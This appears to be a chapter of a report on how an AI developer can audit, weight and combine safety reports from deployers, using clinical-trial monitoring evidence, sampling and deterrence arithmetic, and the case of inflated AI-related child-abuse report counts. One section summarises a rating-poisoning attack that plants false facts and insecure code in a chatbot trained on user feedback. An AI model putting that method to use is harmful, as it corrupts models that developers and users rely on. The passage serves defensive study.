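An hour of checking does the most good where an error would cause more harm, where one sender has a large effect on the pooled result, and where the developer has more reason for doubt. The developer can combine these in one estimate, the expected loss that it avoids per hour:

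(chance of a serious error × chance that the check finds it × loss if nobody finds it) ÷ hours

Suppose a badly wrong pooled rate of harmful conversations would cost the developer $1 million by leaving a dangerous fault in the model unfixed. Suppose also that one sender's error would cause a share of that loss equal to the sender's share of the pooled conversations. The table uses invented figures for three senders.

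| Sender | Share of the pool | Loss if nobody finds the error | Chance of a serious error | Chance that the check finds it | Hours | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank using the API | 20% | $200,000 | 2% | 80% | 10 | $320 |
| Pharmacy company | 4% | $40,000 | 10% | 50% | 8 | $250 |
| Small translation service | 0.1% | $1,000 | 10% | 80% | 4 | $20 |

The bank comes first, even though the developer thinks the pharmacy company is five times as likely to have made a serious error. The inputs are guesses, and slightly different guesses would put the pharmacy company first. But the translation service would stay last unless the guesses were wrong by a factor of more than ten.

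Each additional hour spent on a check is worth less than the one before. A reviewer might find a missing week in the first hour with the bank's log and a mistyped date in the tenth. The developer should move to another sender once the next hour would avoid more loss if spent on that sender. Urgent misuse reports need separate treatment, because the harm from an attack on a hospital doesn't depend on how many conversations the sender contributes.

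Medical research uses a similar rule. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the international standard for trials of medicines on people. Under this standard, a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, should weigh how likely a harm is, how detectable it would be, and how much it would affect the participants and the results. Detectability matters because some errors would be found anyway. For example, the developer would notice a week missing from the bank's log when it looked at its billing totals.

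### What clinical trials learned from checking less

Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on AI deployers. The closest evidence comes from clinical trials. Sponsors traditionally sent staff to each hospital to compare the trial's forms with patients' medical records, often figure by figure. This work, called source data verification, can take a quarter or more of a trial's budget.

Source data verification corrects few figures. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 completed trials. Only 3.7% of the data changed after a hospital first entered it, and source data verification led to changes in 1.1% of it. The researchers worked for drug companies, which pay for verification visits, and for Medidata, which sells software for trials, so they had an interest in showing that the visits were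 wasteful.

The visits may have been more useful for finding events that hospitals had left out. In the median trial, hospitals entered 7.5% of all adverse events within a day of a visit and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the shares were 1.7% and 3.6%. Some of these entries would have arrived anyway, for example after a delayed laboratory result. But Sheetz and colleagues give a good reason to expect a real effect. Someone reviewing a form remotely can see that a blood pressure is missing, but an unrecorded side effect leaves no blank to notice. A developer could likewise spend less time rereading the records it has and more time comparing them with other records to find omissions.

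*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 clinical trials to full or selective checking. Under full checking, staff verified all the data for every patient. Under selective checking in trials of intermediate risk, they visited each site after it had enrolled one or two patients and judged whether it had noticeable problems. They then verified the key data for a random sample of at least half the patients at sites with problems and at least a fifth at the others. They verified all the data for one patient in each sample to catch systematic errors, and they reassessed each site every year.

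Full checking took 2.7 times as much time on site. Independent auditors, who didn't know how staff had checked each site, later found major problems in the files of 996 of 1,618 patients, at similar rates in the two groups of sites. Allowing for chance, full checking could have reduced the frequency of major problems by at most 8.2%.

The experiment excluded high-risk trials, where selective checking would have covered nearly as much as full checking, so it doesn't justify checking the riskiest senders less. Both groups also had many problems, which shows the limits of checking. Brosteanu and colleagues think complicated or overly specific trial rules contributed to these problems. If most deployers fill in the same field wrongly, the developer should probably rewrite the form.

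The wider evidence is similar but limited. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a review of studies published up to March 2021, combined two large comparisons of selective and full checking. Major or critical findings were 1.03 times as common with selective checking, but the plausible range was 0.81 to 1.33, so selective checking could be up to a third worse. In another study in the review, staff found serious problems for 6.4% of participants when they visited sites every year and for 3.8% when they relied on remote checks. The visits cost about $2 million, and none of the problems remote checks missed had a serious effect on patients' safety or the trial's results.

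The most expensive example is a trial of COVID-19 treatments, described in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The funder required extensive checks after the treatment groups had closed, which took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million. The checks changed 0.36% of the 340,532 data fields covered, or about one field for every 50 hours of work, and didn't change any of the trial's conclusions. Hospitals had collected the data carefully from the start, using a short daily checklist for each patient and, at some hospitals, automatic transfer of laboratory results. Error rates were slightly lower after hospitals adopted automatic transfer, at 0.29% compared with 0.37%. A developer might get a similar benefit by giving deployers free logging software.

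Few corrections can also mean that the checkers missed errors. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, reviewed 28 articles and found no absolute measure of how accurate these checks are. Every study that assessed them compared one fallible method with another. They warn against cutting checks without knowing what would then go unnoticed. A developer can measure how well its own staff detect errors by planting known errors in copies of some files and counting how many they find. The share they find can be used in the formula above as an estimate of the chance of finding an error.

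### How many records to read

The formula for missing a behaviour in repeated tries, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a random sample of n records contains no errors, where p is the share of records that are wrong. For a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong record, the developer needs to check 59 records if 5% are wrong and 299 if 1% are. If it checks 300 records and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

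The size of the file hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of it. A sample of 299 works about as well for a log of 4 million conversations as for one of 40,000. But in a test with only 500 answers, five of them wrong, a sample of 225 is enough.

These numbers are correct only if the reader recognises every wrong record. A reader who recognises only 80% of them would need to check 373 records instead of 299.

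The staff time needed depends mostly on how long each record takes to read. *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes a check of data from a British trial of prostate cancer treatments. Two data managers filled in trial forms again from the records of randomly selected patients, without seeing the original forms. This took a mean of 51 minutes per patient. At that pace, 299 records would take about 254 hours. If a pharmacy chat takes three minutes, 299 chats would take about 15 hours. The developer could also have staff classify each chat blind, before they see the company's label.

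### Random checks and checks for cause

These calculations hold only if every record has the same chance of selection. If the pharmacy company picked the 300 conversations, it could pick 300 without problems. Selection can also be biased unintentionally. In the COVID-19 trial, hospitals and monitoring staff chose which patients' records to verify without formal guidance, so the 0.36% error rate may not apply to the 778 patients whose records nobody verified.

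The developer will also want to read records that look suspicious, such as an hour in which all the replies have the same length. These checks for cause find more errors per hour of work, but the developer needs to tally their results separately. Suppose the developer finds one error in 60 random conversations and ten in 40 suspicious ones. The combined rate of 11% would imply 4,400 errors in a log of 40,000 conversations. The random sample alone suggests about 670, though an estimate based on one error is very rough. Brosteanu and colleagues kept the two kinds of check separate by making visits for cause in addition to the planned sample, not in place of part of it.

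Random checks should include senders that look safe, because the developer's idea of who is risky may be wrong. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* looked back at 43 medical studies that staff had monitored according to risk. Studies classified as high-risk tended to have fewer problems, perhaps because stricter regulation had led to better preparation. This result was exploratory and the sample was small, but a developer that checked only its high-risk senders would never discover that the others had more problems.

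### When falsifying pays

Random checks can also influence what senders submit. Suppose a company is tempted to invent a table of test results. If it cares only about money, it will do so unless

audit probability × detection probability × loss if caught > gain

Say the invented table saves the company $10,000 in testing. An audit would expose it 80% of the time, and the company would then lose a contract worth $100,000. If the developer audits 10% of its senders, the company's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $8,000, so falsifying still pays. The two sides are equal at an audit probability of

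10,000 ÷ (0.8 × 100,000) = 12.5%

The developer therefore has to audit more than one sender in eight. The necessary rate rises quickly if a sender has less to lose.

| Loss if caught | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | More than 12.5% |
| $50,000 | More than 25% |
| $20,000 | More than 62.5% |
| $10,000 | Impossible: even auditing everyone isn't enough |

The pharmacy company may be near the bottom of this table. It already has the model's weights on its own servers, so the developer can withhold support and future versions but can't easily take the model away. A company that is about to close, or that can return under a new name, has even less to lose. More audits won't deter companies like these. The developer can instead reduce what they gain from false reports, for example by running the safety tests for them at its own expense, so that they save no money by inventing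 results.

The condition also assumes that senders know how likely they are to be audited. A secret audit rate may deter nobody, so it makes sense for the developer to publish the rate but not the names of those it will audit. Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because senders don't make them on purpose.

### Penalties and honest reporting

Harsher penalties could deter false reports, but they may also suppress honest ones. A company that fears losing its contract over a mistaken misuse report can choose not to send it, and the developer can rarely prove an omission. If a new penalty stopped five of 400 senders from falsifying reports but led 100 others to withhold one genuine report each, the developer would probably know less than before.

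The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or harm to their competitive position. The Forum represents large AI developers, which have their own reasons to want less liability, and the paper offers no data for the claim. The paper also warns that organisations will share less if sharing can trigger a formal duty to report. A deployer's message can trigger such a duty by starting the developer's reporting deadline under the EU's Code of Practice.

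A company that reports an incident to the developer on the day it happens will get some details wrong. If the developer penalizes such errors, the company has a reason to wait until it has investigated fully.

The usual answer is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish anyone for an honest error that they report openly. GovAI recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports of AI incidents, but this recommendation is not evidence that they work. Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The scheme shows that a regulator can forgive honest errors and still punish deliberate ones,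 but it does not show how many extra reports the protection brings in.

A developer could write similar terms into its contracts. It would promise not to penalise a sender that corrects its own information, and reserve sanctions for deliberate falsehood, such as inventing a model's test answers. If it was unclear whether a falsehood was deliberate, the developer would treat it as an error, but could still check that sender more closely in the next quarter.

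The protection for companies that confess has to end when the developer announces an audit. Otherwise, a company could falsify its results, wait to see whether the developer selects it for an audit, and confess only if it does. It would then lose nothing by being selected, so no audit rate would deter it.

### A budget of 500 hours for 400 senders

Suppose a developer has 400 senders and 500 staff hours each quarter for checking them. It can first run automatic comparisons on all 400, which takes little staff time. The European Medicines Agency's guideline suggests looking for signs such as missing data, outliers and an unexpected lack of variability. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, central statistical checks of this kind have improved several measures of data quality.

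The developer then sorts the senders into three groups. It might count a sender as high-risk if the sender supplies a large share of the pooled data, works in a dangerous field or has sent contradictory information before.

| Group | Senders | Checked this quarter | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20 | All 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Medium risk | 80 | A random quarter (20) | 8 | 160 |
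| Low risk | 300 | A random tenth (30) | 4 | 120 |
| Reserve for checks for cause | | | | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 70 | | 500 |

The pharmacy company would probably be in the medium group, because it handles health questions and has no assurance staff but supplies only a modest share of the data. It could expect a check about once a year.

A reviewer can read 80 short chats in four hours, at three minutes each. If 2% of a log's entries are false and the reviewer can recognise them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%, which is the detection probability used in the deterrence example. If only 0.5% are false, the chance drops to 33%, and the audit probability needed for deterrence rises from 12.5% to about 30%.

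The low-risk group's audit probability of 10% is below even the 12.5% threshold. The developer could check four fewer medium-risk senders and use the 32 hours saved to check eight more low-risk ones. It would then audit 20% of the medium-risk group and 12.7% of the low-risk group, both above the threshold. But an undetected error by a medium-risk sender would usually do more harm. The original split makes more sense if low-risk senders would each gain less than $8,000 by falsifying, because a 10% audit probability would then be enough to deter them.

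The developer should decide how it will respond to each result before it draws the samples. The European Medicines Agency's guideline recommends setting acceptable ranges in advance, where relevant, and looking for a systematic problem when a result falls outside them. For a sample of 80 chats, the developer might ask for corrections after one or two errors and start a full check after three or more. Under this rule, a sender with a true error rate of 1% would face a full check about 5% of the time, compared with about 77% for a sender with a true error rate of 5%.

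If misuse reports take as long to assess as security reports do at curl, the 20 reserve hours will cover between one and 13 of them. A developer that receives many urgent reports needs separate staff to assess them, because otherwise those reports will use up the hours set aside for random checks.

Developers should adjust the next quarter's budget based on the results. If three of the 30 low-risk checks reveal serious errors, the best estimate is that about 30 of the 300 low-risk senders have them, though the true number could be between 6 and 80. That would be a reason to check more of the low-risk group and to look for whatever the three senders have in common.

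## Combining information of unequal reliability

After these checks, the developer trusts some records much more than others, but it has to combine them to learn anything about the model as a whole. A recent example from child protection shows how badly this can go. American technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit whose CyberTipline makes the reports available to police. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

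### What the AI-related reports contained

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that AI-generated images of child abuse were flooding the internet, citing 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of that year. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that about 380,000 of them, or 78%, came from Amazon.

None of those reports concerned AI-generated material, an Amazon spokesperson says in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. The article's two journalists found that Amazon had been scanning data it meant to train AI models on and comparing the files with a database of known abuse images. Amazon had deliberately set a low matching threshold to miss as little as possible.

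Amazon (2026) wrote in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 of the year's reports from these scans and judged 99.60% to be false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671. Most of the "AI-related" reports therefore did not involve AI-generated images and, according to Amazon, did not involve abuse either.

NCMEC has since broken down the 2025 total. The rounded figures don't quite add up to 1.5 million.

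| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, with too little detail to tell what it was | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
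| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |

Without Amazon's scans, about 330,000 reports remain, roughly five times the 2024 total of 67,000. That total may include all 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed in 2024. If so, excluding them as well gives a ninefold increase. Pfefferkorn therefore seems to have overcorrected in concluding in January 2026, before this breakdown, that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. Companies also missed a lot of this material. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000.

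### Keeping the status with the record

Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies ticked it for old images in training data, new AI-generated images, text prompts and attempted uploads.

According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that its reports wouldn't contain enough information to act on. The reports included neither the file nor its hash, so NCMEC had nothing to check. NCMEC says it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. It labels a report a "referral" if police can use it and "informational" if it lacks detail or concerns an image that many others have already reported. The New York Times article gave its figure of 485,000 without these labels.

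A developer that pools misuse reports should therefore keep the verification status with each record and publish totals by status. "1,000 misuse reports" is much less useful than "240 confirmed, 510 consistent but unconfirmed, 40 contradicted and 210 uncheckable". If one sender's detection tool later turns out to be faulty, the developer can remove that sender's records and recalculate. The developer must also record what kind of event each report describes. Even the 4,376 matches that Amazon confirmed would be misleading in a count of AI-generated images.

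### Correcting a count for classifier error

Many of the counts that a developer receives come from a classifier, and it can correct these if it knows how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose a tool flags 3% of 10,000 conversations as harmful. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone, is 98%. If the true rate is r, then

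flagged share = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 1.3%

About 128 of the conversations are harmful. The tool flags 103 of them, along with 197 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. It falls to 0.6% if the specificity is 97.5% instead of 98%, and rises to 1.9% if the specificity is 98.5%. If the developer measured the 98% on only 200 harmless conversations, the true specificity could be between 95% and 99.5%, and the corrected rate could be between zero and about 3%.

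The formula stops working when the tool flags fewer conversations than false alarms alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a language model to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers set the corrected figure to zero whenever it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. If a developer gets a zero this way, it isn't proof that nothing happened.

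A flag rate of zero can be even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checked the work of agents handling transactions and caught about a fifth of the known patterns of error. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true error rate from that result. The one-in-five figure counts patterns rather than single replies, and a judge that can't recognise a pattern may miss it every time, however long the log. When such a judge flags one reply in ten, the paper puts the true rate between 29% and 56%, and describes this as an order of magnitude rather than a measurement.

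Error rates measured on one sender's conversations may also be wrong for another's. Suppose the true rate of harmful conversations is 1.5% at the bank and 1.0% at the pharmacy company, and the tool's specificity is 98% on banking chats but only 96% on pharmacy chats, which contain more alarming words. The tool flags 3.2% of the bank's chats and 4.8% of the pharmacy company's. If the developer corrects both figures with the bank's error rates, it gets the correct 1.5% for the bank but 3.5% for the pharmacy company. The pharmacy company's rate then appears to be more than twice the bank's, although it is actually lower.

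Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real data. An AI judge graded two small models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality on each model before sharing error rates between them, though this takes some of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

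### Correcting all reports from a verified sample

The developer can often skip the classifier's error rates and measure the overall bias directly. Suppose it receives 2,200 misuse reports in a year and checks 200 of them in full, chosen at random as in the previous section. The senders called 60% of the unchecked 2,000 severe. Among the 200 checked reports, they called 58% severe, but the developer found only 41% to be so. The senders overstated the share by 17 percentage points, so the corrected figure is

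60% − (58% − 41%) = 43%

To work out the uncertainty, the developer needs to know how often it disagreed with the senders. Say it downgraded 40 of the 200 reports and upgraded 6, a disagreement rate of 23%. The standard error is then

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 2,000 + (0.23 − 0.17²) ÷ 200) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 36% and 50%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, so checking more reports would narrow the range, but receiving more unchecked ones would hardly help.

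This method is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed to combine many machine-made labels with a few human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the method gives more precise results than the Rogan–Gladen formula when samples are large.

In this example, though, the corrected estimate is barely more precise than one that ignores the senders. The 200 checked reports alone give 41%, plus or minus 6.8 points, compared with 6.6 after the correction. A refined version called PPI++ does better by weighting the senders' labels according to how informative they are. The share of reports the senders called severe was 2 points higher among the unchecked reports than among the checked ones. PPI++ adds about half of that difference to the 41%, which gives 42%, plus or minus 5.7. To get the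 same precision from checked reports alone, the developer would have to check about 290, so the senders' labels on 2,000 reports replace about 90 checks.

The correction applies to the total and can't show which reports are exaggerated. Subtracting 17 points from every sender's figure would make the careful senders' figures too low. The method also assumes the developer's own verdict is correct.

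### Senders with few records

The developer may want to estimate each sender's error rate to decide how much weight to give that sender's unchecked records. Suppose it checks four of the pharmacy company's records and finds two wrong. Four records are too few to conclude that the company's error rate is 50%, but using the 10% average for all senders would ignore the only evidence about this company.

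Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. The developer adds some imaginary records with the average error rate to each sender's real ones. With 20 imaginary records, two of them wrong, the pharmacy company's estimate is

(2 + 2) ÷ (4 + 20) ≈ 17%

A bank with 100 errors in 200 checked records would get an estimated error rate of (100 + 2) ÷ (200 + 20), or 46%, because it has enough checked records to outweigh the average.

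The number of imaginary records should depend on how much senders differ. If senders with hundreds of checked records all have error rates near 10%, the developer can add more than 20. If their rates range from 1% to 60%, it should add only a few. The average should come from similar senders, such as other small companies that run fine-tuned models themselves. Partial pooling also underestimates the error rate of a small company that invents everything. If the next four records are wrong too, the estimate rises only to 29%. The method is reasonable for weighting records, but a low estimate is weak evidence that a sender is honest.

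### Medians and trimmed means

A single extreme value can distort an average of the senders' figures. It has much less effect on the median, which is the middle figure when all are in order. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest figures and averages the rest. The table starts with ten honest deployers whose rates of harmful conversations are 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 1.0%.

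| Senders | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (two dropped at each end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest deployers | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| The ten, plus one reporting 50% | 5.05% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| The ten, plus five reporting zero | 0.37% | 0.30% | 0.33% |
| The ten, plus eleven reporting zero | 0.26% | 0% | 0.21% |

Both methods cope well with one deployer that typed 50 instead of 0.5, but not with a coordinated group. Five coordinated deployers pull all three figures down by a third or more, and once they outnumber the honest ones, the median does worse than the plain mean. The only real defence is to know who the senders are, so that the developer can count five deployers as one if they share an owner, a bank account or a server.

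These averages have another drawback: they give the small translation service the same weight as the bank, so they describe the typical deployer rather than the typical conversation. They also discard the figures that might matter most. A deployer that honestly reports 50% may have found a dangerous fault, so the developer should leave that figure out of the average but investigate it the same day.

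### When the information changes the model

Developers train the model on some of the information they receive, and a few false records can do far more damage in training data than in a count. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that a user with no special access could insert false claims into a chatbot's model by selectively rating its answers thumbs up or thumbs down, provided the developer later trained on those ratings.

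In one experiment, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings about false financial news with 10,000 genuine ones. The trained model then chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without poisoning. The effect depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not their share. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while the genuine ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them. By contrast, 100 false records among 10,100 can shift a simple percentage by only about one point. The poisoning barely changed the model's scores on a general knowledge test, so a routine test after training wouldn't have revealed the attack.

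The attack's main results come from a small open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and they were much weaker under another common training method. When the researchers asked open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, the model repeated the false facts in only 16% of answers, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned. But it wrote insecure code in 60% of open programming tasks when 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned. Commercial developers may have defences that the researchers couldn't test.

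*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) shows how to calculate limits on the harm from poisoned data that keeps arriving while a system learns. It includes a test on human ratings of answers, but the scoring model is far simpler than a large language model. For now, a developer has good reason to check every record it trains on, or at least to cap how many can come from one account. Using a verified sample to correct for the poisoning won't help, because that fixes an average but leaves the poisoned records in the training data.

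### Different thresholds for different uses

How much confirmation a record needs depends on what the developer wants to do with it. Amazon's threshold made sense for its original purpose of removing files. Amazon lost almost nothing by removing a million of the billions of files it had scanned, even if 99.6% of those removed were harmless. The same threshold worked very badly for reporting, because Amazon made about 251 reports for each one it later confirmed. NCMEC shares a list of hashes with 78 companies, which use it to find and remove images. An error on that list would spread to all of them, so analysts review a file at least three times before adding it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

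The most important consequence for a developer is that it should set different thresholds for acting on bad news and good news. Suppose a deployer on its API reports that an assistant has begun e-mailing customers' records to strangers. The developer can't confirm this yet, but it can switch off the assistant's e-mail tool for two days. That would cost the deployer $5,000 in lost work and, if the report is true, prevent $200,000 of harm. The precaution is worth taking if the chance that the report is true exceeds 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5%.

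An unconfirmed good result deserves much less trust, because a deployer with an unsafe assistant might well report one too. Suppose 90% of deployers with safe assistants would report a good result, and so would 80% of those with unsafe ones, perhaps after choosing their best run. A good result then raises the chance that an assistant is safe from 50% to only 53%. If the developer reruns the test, and 90% of safe assistants but only 10% of unsafe ones would pass, a pass raises the chance from 50% to 90%. A published claim of safety should rest on results the developer has confirmed by rerunning the test.

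| Use | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| A short precaution that is easy to reverse | An authentic sender and no contradiction |
| An estimate of how common something is | Nothing for each record, but a random verified sample and totals by status |
| Training the model | Confirmation of each record |
| A lasting restriction on a user or deployer | Confirmation, and a chance to reply |
| A public claim of safety | Confirmation, preferably by someone outside the company |

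A low threshold for acting on bad news makes false alarms more likely. If one in ten reports like the e-mail one is true, the developer spends $50,000 on ten precautions to prevent $200,000 of harm. If only one in 251 is true, as with Amazon's scans, it spends about $1.25 million to prevent the same amount of harm. Deployers whose tools are repeatedly shut off would also stop reporting, and a competitor could use false reports to disrupt a rival.

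The objection therefore holds for some kinds of report but not others, and the developer can learn which only by checking how each alarm turned out. It also helps to keep precautions narrow and let them lapse after a few days unless new evidence supports them. The developer should apply extra caution when it decides how to act, not when it makes its estimate, because counting every unconfirmed severe report as true would inflate the estimate, as happened with the 1.5 million figure.

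### The developer's own interest

So far the developer has judged everyone else's information, but it has a stake in the result. Bad news can delay a release, alarm customers or trigger a report to a regulator. The developer can also dismiss bad news in many defensible ways, such as labelling a report uncheckable, merging it with a duplicate, or stopping after ten failed attempts to reproduce a rare behaviour.

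The bias can also enter the statistics. In the verified sample, the developer rated 41% of reports as severe, while the senders rated 58% as severe. The senders may have exaggerated, or the developer's staff may have been lenient. If an outsider reread the same 200 reports and rated 50% as severe, the corrected share for the whole pool would be 52% instead of 43%.

Amazon's review raises the same difficulty. Amazon had an interest in clean training data, and it reviewed its own reports and rejected 99.6% of them. It may well have been right, since it had knowingly chosen a threshold that would produce many false matches. But the original reports contained no files, so NCMEC couldn't have used them to check a sample of the rejections.

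The simplest remedy is for the developer to keep every rejected report, with its original evidence. If twenty deployers each report the same odd behaviour over a year, a reviewer who sees the reports one at a time may reasonably dismiss each one. Someone can notice the pattern only if the developer has kept the reports.

The developer should also give the sender a specific reason. "Not reproduced" is hard to answer, but from "not reproduced in 50 tries on the base model" the pharmacy company can tell that the developer tested the wrong version, and probably too few times. The company can then appeal, with new evidence, to somebody who didn't make the first decision and whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date. Many mistakes will still go uncorrected, because a company with twelve employees may not think one report is worth appealing.

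Outside review can find wrongly rejected reports even when the sender doesn't pursue them. Suppose the developer rejected 500 reports last year, and an independent reviewer reads 60 of them, chosen at random. If the reviewer would have accepted nine, the developer probably rejected about 75 good reports, though the number could be anywhere from 35 to 130. The reviewer should also read some accepted reports, without knowing which ones the developer accepted. If the developer's errors are mostly dismissals of bad news, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

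GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of the most serious cases, including near misses. It notes that the investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and left important questions open. EU rules didn't require an external investigation, and Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems in other industries rarely combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because people report less when they fear a fine. A reviewer who checks rejected reports may therefore get more cooperation if somebody else decides on penalties.

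Outside attention changed Amazon's practice. Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. By August, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon staff were confirming matches from the public web before reporting them, and the company's reports included the files and their source addresses. The committee credits Grassley, but Bloomberg's article had already exposed the problem in January. A developer choosing an outside reviewer would do better to avoid one that it funds or whose board it sits on. Amazon has both ties to NCMEC, although NCMEC still criticised it publicly.

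## What to ask of small deployers and fine-tuners

In earlier sections, the pharmacy company had to keep a hash chain, store random seeds, register its tests in advance and lend the developer its weights. A bank could give this work to a department, but at a company of twelve people it would fall to someone who already has another job. If the developer asks for too much, it will get hurried answers, invented ones or none. The developer therefore needs to know what small senders can manage and which tasks it should take over.

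### What small senders can manage

The best evidence comes from Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made AI models, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

The respondents knew about the risks, but their practices were much weaker. For example, 97% rated the content of fine-tuning data as very or extremely important. Yet of the safety practices in the survey, they were least likely to collect users' feedback on safety problems, and about 13% never did. Keeping clear documentation also ranked near the bottom. A developer that asks these companies for misuse reports and usable logs is therefore asking for two of the things they do least.

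In the survey, 83% of respondents agreed that a shortage of people made safety work difficult, and 74% said the same of money and time. Some interviewees tested a model by asking it a few random questions and reading the answers. One large company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, but a small team had only a verbal agreement that nobody would take devices with sensitive data out of the office. That team would have no written data policy to send if a developer asked for one.

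Developers cause part of the problem. Respondents rated poor documentation of models and datasets as big a problem as the shortage of people. Some interviewees also trusted well-known companies to have dealt with safety already, so a developer and a fine-tuner may each be relying on the other to do it.

Gao and colleagues recruited through Hugging Face, starting with the largest organisations, so small companies may be worse placed than these figures suggest. The researchers also didn't ask what companies send to the developers of their models.

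### What compliance and outside review cost

Published cost estimates are rough, and none covers the exchange of safety information alone. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or increase development costs by up to 17%. For a €60,000 fine-tuning project, 17% would be €10,200, so the two estimates differ greatly for a small company.

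*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) describes a survey of 15 people, 47% of whom spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking their duties under laws such as the AI Act. The survey wasn't limited to small companies, and most organisations were still at an early stage of preparation, so the hours may rise.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures on staff time. The researchers tested a method for outside review on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the tool and seven about the housing system, for one to two hours each, so the interviews took between four and 14 hours per system. A full review would take longer, because the pilots didn't collect data, performance results or documentation.

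Both organisations in the study had more than 1,000 employees. At the pharmacy company, two people could probably answer all the questions in four hours, but the company has only twelve employees. Participants in the study suggested asking people less about stages they hadn't worked on and replacing some interviews with e-mails. Staff had left during both projects, which created gaps in what the remaining staff knew. A company of twelve could lose all knowledge of a test when one person resigns, which is a good reason to record the details automatically during the test.

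Outside review faces obstacles besides cost. One expert who spoke to Kim and colleagues couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it.

### Industry's objection, and the replies

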